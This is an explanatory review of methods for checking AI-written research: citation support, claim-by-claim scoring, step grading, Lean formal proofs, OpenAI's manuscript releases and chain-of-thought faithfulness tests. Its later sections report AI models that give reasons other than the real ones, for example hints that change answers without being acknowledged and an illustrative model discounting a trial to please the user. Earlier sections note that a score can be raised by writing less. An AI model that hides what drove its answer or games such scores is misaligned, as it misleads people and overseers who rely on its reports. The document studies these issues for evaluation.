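Giving a model longer excerpts from its sources may reduce citation errors, though many remain. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model write cited briefs on 63 research topics and varied the length of the excerpt it received from each source. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters increased the share of cited claims that an automatic checker judged supported by their sources from 45 to 58 percent. Most of the gain came by 800 characters.

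Chaganti also tried repairing the model's finished briefs by removing, rewriting or re-citing weak claims. The repairs raised the support score, but the repaired briefs cited fewer of the papers they should have.

### Accurate citations of wrong sources

When the altered passages in *Cited but Unused* made every source wrong, between 84 and 99 percent of the claims with a clear result repeated the false value. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters could give the original value without any passages for 220 claims, and it still repeated the false one for 191 of them.

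The largest Qwen model was more cautious than the other five models. Of 420 claims, it kept the remembered value in 56 and repeated the false value without objection in 224. In the other 140, it reported both values and objected that the source seemed wrong. This is the most useful response for a reader, and the other models almost never gave it.

Users usually want a model to follow the source, since the model's memory may be wrong or out of date. But a support check gives credit for following the source even when the source is wrong. In this experiment, most of the false answers had accurate citations, and the answers that kept the original value cited passages that contradicted them.

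In practice, sources are more often poor or irrelevant than deliberately falsified. Chaganti compared briefs written from the papers that experts had cited on a topic with briefs written from search results. About a third of the papers cited in the search-based briefs were not on the experts' lists. At the highest reading limit, the sources supported 58.0 percent of cited claims in one set of briefs and 58.1 percent in the other, so the support score could not be used to tell which briefs had the better sources.

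*Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports that for most of the models it tested, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common on high-stakes questions as on others. It also describes answers that misrepresent suitable sources, for example by dropping a crucial qualifier or reversing the direction of a finding.

Abbas and colleagues gave every passage the same false value, so the model had no conflicting sources to compare. Search results often conflict, and MS-Agent's research notes have a separate field for contradicting evidence. But the tests that Hirsch and colleagues ran check only whether a sentence's inputs support it, so a report that omitted the contradicting evidence could pass every step.

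## Checking an answer claim by claim, step by step or by formal proof

Hirsch and colleagues judged whole sentences, but a sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. Other researchers split factual answers into claims and arguments into steps. In mathematics, they can make the steps small enough for a computer to verify every inference. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but somebody still has to check how they fit together.

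### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose an answer includes the sentence "The region adopted the programme in 2019 and its readmissions fell the next year, so it worked." A claim-by-claim check would go like this:

1. Split the sentence into claims: the region adopted the programme in 2019, its readmissions fell the next year, it worked.
2. Restore the context, so that each claim makes sense alone. "The next year" becomes 2020, and the "it" that worked becomes the programme.
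3. Look for evidence on each claim separately.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
5. Combine the verdicts into one verdict or score for the answer.

*FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) combines the verdicts into a percentage. It splits an answer into *n* "atomic facts", each a short statement with a single piece of information, and checks them against a chosen source of knowledge:

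$$\text{score} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the source supports fact number *i* and 0 if it doesn't. A biography with 20 atomic facts, 17 of them supported by the source, scores 17/20, or 85 percent. A system's overall score is the average over the questions it answers.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision, not recall. A system can raise its score by writing less or by declining to answer when it might be wrong. In the example above, cutting the biography to its five safest facts would raise the score to 100 percent.

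*OpenFActScore* (2025) says the formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The last assumption is the hardest to accept. An answer about a sick dog would score 90 percent if it got nine facts right and the dose wrong. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, weights claims by risk instead. If the dose counted ten times as much as each of the other facts, the same answer would score 9/19, or 47 percent.

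Weighting doesn't help if the error is in how the claims are connected. Take the sentence "Readmissions fell in 2020 because the region adopted the programme in 2019." A splitter might extract two facts, that readmissions fell in 2020 and that the region adopted the programme in 2019. Both are true, so the sentence scores 100 percent, although neither fact includes its main point, that one caused the other. A more careful splitter would add a third claim, that the programme caused the fall. The score would then drop to 67 percent, and the checker would need evidence from comparable regions to judge that claim.

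True claims can also combine into a false description. Suppose two surgeons are named Anna Berg. One trained in Oslo, and the other won a prize for transplant research. A biography that attributes both facts to one Anna Berg matches neither woman, even though a source supports each claim. Restoring each claim's context by writing out the full name wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both women have that name.

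### When splitting helps the checker

Software usually splits an answer into claims, and it makes mistakes. *VetScore* reports a manual check of 120 passages, which found problems in how the software had split 11 of them. In five, the meaning had shifted slightly. In three, the software hadn't split the passage fully, in two it had left a word such as "it" unexplained, and in one it had produced a claim with no useful information. Correcting the 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 passages, so the mistakes had little effect overall.

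The main reason to split a claim is that a checker can miss one false part when the rest is true. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a three-part medical claim, one part of which gave the wrong direction for the degeneration of a type of neuron. A model judging the whole claim can let strong evidence for two parts outweigh the evidence against the third. After the researchers split the claim, the model judged the false part alone and reached the right verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same weakness in its own errors, where software had not split a complex claim and the checker accepted it on partial evidence.

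The benefit of splitting a claim depends on how the software combines the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two conflicting ways. In one passage the majority of sub-claims decides the verdict, and in another a single refuted sub-claim refutes the whole claim. Under the majority rule, the software would accept a claim with two true parts and one false part, which is the error that splitting was meant to fix.

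The stricter rule also rejects more true claims, because each extra part is another chance for the checker to wrongly reject the whole claim. In the test by Leung and colleagues, even the least strict model judge wrongly rejected 18 percent of good citations. If a checker wrongly rejected each part of a true three-part claim at that rate, independently of the others, it would reject the whole claim 1 − 0.82³ = 45 percent of the time.

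Studies disagree about whether splitting helps. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, attribute the mixed results to a trade-off in which simpler claims are easier to verify but splitting introduces noise. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models. It also multiplied the cost by two to four, so the paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

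Evidence is mixed on whether splitting helps with claims about numbers, even though a comparison contains at least two quantities to look up. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved performance on such claims by 31.6 percent, though the software sometimes split a claim too finely or not enough. But *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made the checking of numerical claims worse. Some of the sub-questions concerned side issues, and the model drifted from the main point. The model also checked each claim several times and kept the best attempt. These attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, so splitting had little to add.

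*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. On a set of rumours, splitting claims raised the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, by about six points out of 100 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. The gain almost disappeared when every sub-claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered the score by nearly seven points.

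This suggests that splitting a sentence is most useful to a reader who then looks for separate evidence on each part. For the readmissions programme, that would mean finding the trial, the date of adoption and the regional figures, instead of comparing all three claims with one news article. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes adjusting the split to suit the claim, because a fixed rule may struggle when some claims contain many more facts than others.

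### Grading each step of an argument

An argument needs a different kind of check, because each step depends on earlier ones. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. Checking only the result would miss this error, so the steps need to be checked too.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether grading individual steps could help a model find right answers. They collected 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems and trained a checking model to predict them. For each new problem, another model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and the checking model chose the one it rated highest. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a checking model trained only on final answers and 69.6 percent for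 taking the most common answer. The team scored only the final answers, so these figures don't measure how many of the chosen solutions had sound steps throughout.

*ProcessBench* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests step checking directly. It contains 3,400 written solutions in which human experts marked the first mistake, if there was one. A checker has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is right. Its score combines its accuracy on solutions with an error, $a_e$, and its accuracy on solutions without one, $a_c$:

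$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A checker that approved every solution would score zero, because it would miss every faulty one. GPT-4o scored 79.2 out of 100 at checking solutions to school word problems but 53.5 on the hardest set of Olympiad-level problems. The reasoning model o1-mini fell less, from 93.2 to 82.4. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones probably do better, but these scores show that a checker's performance on easy problems is a poor guide to its performance on hard ones.

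*Hard2Verify* (2025) brought the test closer to current use with open-ended problems from very recent Olympiads and solutions written by leading models, whose mistakes may be subtle. Its grading is strict, and a step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. If step 4 of a ten-step solution is wrong and all the later steps use it, seven steps are wrong. Under the more forgiving rule that many school examiners use, only step 4 would lose marks. A percentage of correct steps therefore means little without the grading rule. The first wrong step matters most to a reader, who can ignore everything that depends on it until someone fixes it.

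Proofs of research problems are even harder to check than Olympiad proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading experts in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Olympiad graders can work from an official solution, but a research proof may take a route that few people know well enough to judge.

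An AI checker can make mistakes even when it has a human proof to compare against. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in proofs written by AI. Two experts reviewed every flag, confirming 26 and overturning three. In the overturned cases, the proposition concerned only square numbers, but the human proof also dealt with cubes, and the judge had marked the AI's proofs as incomplete for leaving the cubes out. About 90 percent of the judge's flags were therefore correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed. Missed errors are the greater danger when an argument has one well-hidden flaw, as in the arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied.

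### What a proof assistant guarantees

Mathematicians can write a proof for a proof assistant instead of relying on a fallible judge to check each step. Lean, now the best known, is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every inference follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already checked. Confident wording doesn't affect this check. A proof also doesn't become less certain as it grows longer, as it would if each step had a small chance of being wrong.

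An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of the missing part, which Lean accepts with a warning, or by adding an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Both are easy to find because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. If neither appears, a reader can skip the proof and concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should.

Sometimes they don't mean what a mathematician would expect. Lean's main library, mathlib, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so Lean accepts this:

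```
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 1
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof cites `div_zero`, the library's theorem that dividing by zero gives zero. Mathlib uses this convention because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, and it would be tedious to prove that the denominator isn't zero each time one writes a fraction. The convention causes no contradiction, because the theorems that would clash with it carry an extra condition. For example, the rule that (*a*/*b*) × *b* = *a* requires *b* to be nonzero.

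It can cause trouble for someone who forgets it. In ordinary mathematics, no real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0. In Lean, one can prove that such a number exists:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

If an AI system translated a claim about 1/*x* into Lean without adding that *x* isn't zero, the kernel could accept a proof that uses *x* = 0. The proof would be valid, but the original author would consider the statement it proves false. Adding `x ≠ 0` to the statement fixes the problem, but the kernel can't detect that the condition is missing.

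### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Errors like this survive careful review. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations by hand. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra search for mistakes, and confirmed the findings themselves. This search revealed errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The researchers fixed everything they found and have learned of no further mistranslations since the release.

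A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 fixes for mistranslations. Some statements may have needed several fixes, so these figures don't give an error rate, but mistranslations are clearly common. They also matter more as proofs become easier to get, because inaccurate statements then make up a larger part of the remaining risk. By the same date, an AI system called Axiom Prover had supplied accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements.

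Definitions within a proof can go wrong in the same way. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attempt to formalise a theorem behind a result on quantum entanglement and computation. In one place, the definitions made an equation true automatically, so there was nothing left to prove. In another, an early version assumed the existence of the object that the proof was supposed to construct. The first mistake is like defining a programme's effect as whatever happens to readmissions after it starts, and then proving that it had an effect.

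These faults made the project look closer to completion than it was, because the number of "sorry" placeholders measures how much proof is missing only if the statements are right. At one stage a single "sorry" was left. Restoring the intended meaning of the statements raised the number to ten, and the team closed the last one on 23 May, after adding a missing condition to the main theorem. The team also checked earlier versions with a program that looks for this kind of hidden fault. It flagged 63 items in the version from 6 May and none from 11 May onwards.

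### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has released several batches of mathematics written by its models, with different amounts of formal checking. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), it published ten results in a 249-page document on 1 August 2026, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error that remains unresolved in a main result. They didn't reconstruct the ten proofs, and the evidence varies between results. Other researchers have independently reused the proof method from one chapter. For another chapter, later work confirms that a well-known conjecture is false, but nobody has independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim about it.

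On 8 September, OpenAI followed with a solution, formalised in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages.

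The release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, where each family is a main result with any related arguments or alternative proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some unformalised results could contain problems and said it would fix them quickly.

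Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the faults. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found them in an internal audit, while Infobae reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

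Only 17 of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn or revised, but that is a poor guide to the true error rate because most of the checking has barely begun. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven of interest, and only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

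Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which make up thousands of the roughly 4,000 it posed. The failures matter because even a good filter lets through many bad proofs if it is given enough of them. Suppose the model had really solved 300 problems and written plausible but wrong proofs for the other 3,700. A check that approved all the good proofs and just 2 percent of the bad ones would pass 300 good proofs and 74 bad ones, so about a fifth of the published results would be wrong. The real error rate may be much lower, but outsiders can't work it out without knowing how many wrong proofs the model produced and how well OpenAI filtered them.

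Poor writing slows the review. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol for its opinion, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That is a reason to look closely at the result, but a model can wrongly accept or reject a proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which seems sensible because mathematicians could then have begun with the results that needed the least checking.

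Experts have given more attention to OpenAI's work on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann Hypothesis holds that all the zeros of interest have real part exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims a weaker result, that none has a real part above 7/8, and another gives a still weaker limit of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have analyzed this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. On 22 October, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. He and others were still reviewing it, according to kwnorton's newsletter *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*.

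### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

A month later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The Lean and mathlib communities announced within a day that they had verified it, though no person could read that much code in that time.

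The communities had to rule out several ways Lean could accept a bad proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

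Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The programs check the proof's steps, but they would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that people therefore compared the formal statement with the accepted version of the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled the 175,187 modules and checked which axioms the theorems relied on.

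The Riemann Hypothesis is unusually well suited to this kind of check because its statement is much shorter than its proof. Mathlib's version takes a few lines. It excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no ordinary value and the library had to assign one, much as it did for 1/0. A reader who knows the subject can inspect those lines and the definitions behind them, and let software check the other 17 million. A theorem that depends on many new definitions would take much longer to inspect.

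If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, no zero of interest has a real part above 7/8 or 11/12, so OpenAI's weaker claims are also true. The arguments in OpenAI's manuscripts could still be invalid, since a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. A formal proof also doesn't explain why the result holds. James Maynard of the University of Oxford pointed out that mathematicians still have to find the essential ideas in the formalisation. At the time of IlSoftware.it's report, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved.

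### Re-running a data analysis

Formal proof can't settle most research questions, but many answers depend on a calculation that a reader can repeat. If an AI system supplies its code and data, a reader can rerun the code to see whether it produces the reported number. This catches figures that the model invented or copied wrongly, but not mistakes in the code, because rerunning the code repeats them.

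Such mistakes can invalidate a published mathematical proof. Some proofs rely on a computer to verify a long list of numerical bounds, with the code published as a certificate. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined one such certificate from a leading journal of mathematical physics and found 11 defects that affect the proof, giving exact counterexamples to several bounds in the code. The theorem may still be true, but the certificate doesn't prove it. Re-running the program would not have revealed the defects. Finding them required comparing the code with the formulas it was supposed to implement.

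Code can also be free of errors and still answer the wrong question. Return to the region that discharged 10,000 patients one year and 8,500 the next, with readmissions falling from 1,800 to 1,530. An AI system asked for the change in readmissions might write this:

```
before, after = 1800, 1530
print((after - before) / before)      # -0.15
```

The code correctly reports a fall of 15 percent, and it will do so every time. A reader who wanted to know whether patients had become less likely to return would need a different calculation:

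```
print(1530 / 8500 - 1800 / 10000)     # 0.0
```

The rate hasn't changed. Both scripts are reproducible, and nothing in the first one's output suggests that the second would be more useful.

The choice of analysis matters with real data too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link, and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). The teams made different but defensible decisions, such as which other player characteristics to adjust for. Re-running one team's code would have confirmed that team's estimate but not shown how much it depended on those decisions.

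A reader can probe an AI system's analysis in a similar way. Changing a few values in the data and rerunning the code shows whether the result depends on the data or the model typed the answer into the script. Comparing the number of rows before and after each stage can reveal patients whom the code dropped without explanation. The reader can also ask for other reasonable analyses, such as rates instead of counts or a different starting year, and see whether the conclusion holds. A model can write these variations in minutes, but it may repeat the same bad assumption in all of them, so it helps if someone who knows the subject chooses at least a few.

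## Tests of whether displayed reasoning produced the answer

An author's motives don't matter when a reader can check every step of a proof or rerun a calculation. But most research conclusions also depend on judgements about which evidence to weigh, and the text may not give the real reasons for those. Suppose an AI system reviews five trials of a readmissions programme, sets aside the least favourable one, saying it had only 200 patients, and concludes that the programme works. The reader can confirm the number of patients. But if the system really dropped the trial because the user had mentioned hoping for good news, it may find some other fault in the next unfavourable trial, and the reader will see a series of plausible decisions that all favour the programme.

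Researchers test whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer, much as they test citations by removing or altering sources.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful reasoning trace would mention that.

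Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where hints changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes their results: Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25 percent of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

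Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The written hints changed 10,276 answers. A model judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7 percent of the traces behind them, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the type of hint and the method of counting made a lot:

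| What the hint claims | Model judge | Keywords first, then judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took B from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first method tested whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any trace that contained a telltale word such as "professor", and judges reviewed only the rest. The gap for the professor hint therefore suggests that many traces mention the professor but give some other reason for choosing B. A reader of such a trace would at least know that the professor's opinion might have influenced the answer.

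These differences make it unwise to quote a single faithfulness rate for a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young also asked each question without a hint only once, so a few of the answers may have changed by chance.

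### Cutting short or corrupting the trace

A second test changes the reasoning but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it to answer from there. If a model gives the same answer without the remaining steps, those steps probably didn't produce it.

The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 percent, even though the correct option was closer to 6. The written steps clearly affected this answer.

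The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. Without any reasoning steps, the model could answer most of the science questions but couldn't answer most of the algebra problems.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied this pattern in three small models. They took correct solutions, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. This is how often it then reached a wrong answer:

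| Model | School maths problems | Exam questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The figures for the puzzles are probably too high. Human reviewers checked a random sample of Gemma's puzzle runs and found that the error had carried through in 24 percent of them. The software had counted 44 percent, partly because it mis-scored some answers. A comparison within arithmetic is more convincing. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of runs on the school problems and 64.5 percent on harder, multistep arithmetic.

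A model that recovers from a planted error may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Correcting it doesn't make the trace unfaithful, since a careful reasoner would do the same. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart with a model judge, which classed from 4 to 89 percent of the recoveries as silent, depending on its instructions.

The result suggests that a wrong step matters more when the task is hard for the model. On an easy task, the answer may well be right despite the mistake, because the model didn't need that step.

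### Steps that look important

The turning points in a long trace are hard to recognise. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. One step in the model's trace considers a possible error in the problem setup, and a later step considers a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checking, but the first made no difference, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

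To measure this, Du and colleagues stopped the trace at each step and had the model finish it many times, usually 50. If *v* is the share of these continuations that end in the original answer, then

$$\text{importance of a step} = v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}}$$

In mathematics solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2 percent of steps clearly changed *v* by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other models to find those steps from the text alone, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training models for the task helped with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where 55 to 60 percent of their most confident picks were right, compared with 8 to 16 percent in correct solutions. The researchers didn't test human readers, who might do better, although traces from reasoning models can run to hundreds of steps.

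A step that is unimportant in this sense can still be essential to the argument. If a model would calculate a subtotal correctly every time, writing it down doesn't change *v*, but the conclusion still depends on the subtotal. A reader who wants to know whether the conclusion follows should therefore check that step.

Du and colleagues also found that larger models and those in reasoning mode more often had a high *v* at the first step, meaning they were already likely to reach the right answer. This may only mean that their reasoning reliably succeeds, because every continuation lets the model keep reasoning. It doesn't show that the models had effectively solved the problem before they began, as Du and colleagues infer.

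Their method reveals more when combined with a hint. They gave the model 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, and hinted that the narrator wasn't. The hint raised the model's agreement with that verdict from 37 to 95 percent. The share of traces with at least one step that mattered fell from 58 to 15 percent. In most cases the hint seems to have settled the verdict, and the reasoning that followed made no measurable difference.

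### Judging one trace at a time

All these tests need many runs, whereas a reader usually has one answer and one trace. For Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled more than 1,000 individual traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful:

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Shen and colleagues stress that correctness and faithfulness are distinct. Nearly a quarter of the correct answers had unfaithful traces, compared with about half of the wrong ones, so the two are still related. Some of that link may come from how the traces were labeled. The experts couldn't see inside the models, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps or contradictions, which are also signs of bad reasoning. If a model settled on its answer first and then wrote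 a coherent explanation, the text might show none of these signs. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about artificial problems, where a consistent chain of steps isn't enough to tell whether the model reasoned step by step or explained its answer afterward.

Automatic detectors did not even reliably reproduce the experts' labels. The best general method, a model judge that assessed the whole trace, scored between 42 and 79 out of 100, with lower scores on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on the two smaller models. Unfaithful traces were rarer in those two stronger models, which lowers this kind of score, so the lower scores don't prove that their traces were more deceptive.

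### Whether an incomplete trace is still informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any short account in words has to leave things out. They took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one, so some traces had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

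That is a fair objection to calling such traces mere decoration, but it doesn't help someone weighing evidence. The hint may have led the model to write different reasons, and those reasons may then have led it to the answer. In the review of five trials, the remark about the number of patients could have contributed to the conclusion, while the user's hopes could explain why the system looked for a fault only in that trial. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise treats a trace's necessity and its completeness as separate properties, because a trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit something important from the prompt.

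Zaman and Srivastava also show that asking repeatedly makes it more likely that at least one trace will mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance came close to 90 percent for one small model after 16 attempts. That sounds reassuring, but if each trace independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

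A reader who sees only one trace would then usually miss it. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts barely helped with hints hidden in data tags or visual patterns.

A stronger reply is that traces are informative when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. Du and colleagues attribute this view to Emmons and colleagues and to Sydney Von Arx of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The corruption tests support it, at least for arithmetic and puzzles. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) adds only weak evidence about the role of difficulty. It reports that the effects of planted errors on a model's internal signals lasted in hard cases and faded quickly in easy ones, but it defines hard cases as those where planted errors hurt the model's performance.

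The reply is less help with research judgements. When a model has to write out a long calculation, a reader can check the steps directly, whatever produced them. But a model may be able to decide which of five trials to trust without writing any steps, and then the reader has little besides the stated reasons. Shen and colleagues found more unfaithful traces on factual and biomedical questions than on logic and mathematics, which fits this concern. Which tasks require written steps also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, so a trace that was informative for one model may not be for its successor.

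### Summaries in place of traces

Many users never see a model's full reasoning trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic's interface showed a summary of the reasoning, while the DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral interfaces showed the full text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the full reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the summary. It also reports that in 9 of 18 traces from one model on competition problems, the answer appeared before its derivation.

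An early answer like that is a sign that the derivation may be an afterthought, and a summary of the reasoning can easily omit the early answer. A summary also makes errors harder to locate, because a faulty step may come from either the model's reasoning or the summarising. Without the full text, nobody outside the company can run tests that cut the trace short or corrupt it.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace when checking whether a hint influenced a model. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 responses in which a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of these responses, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 percent of traces and in none of the answers.

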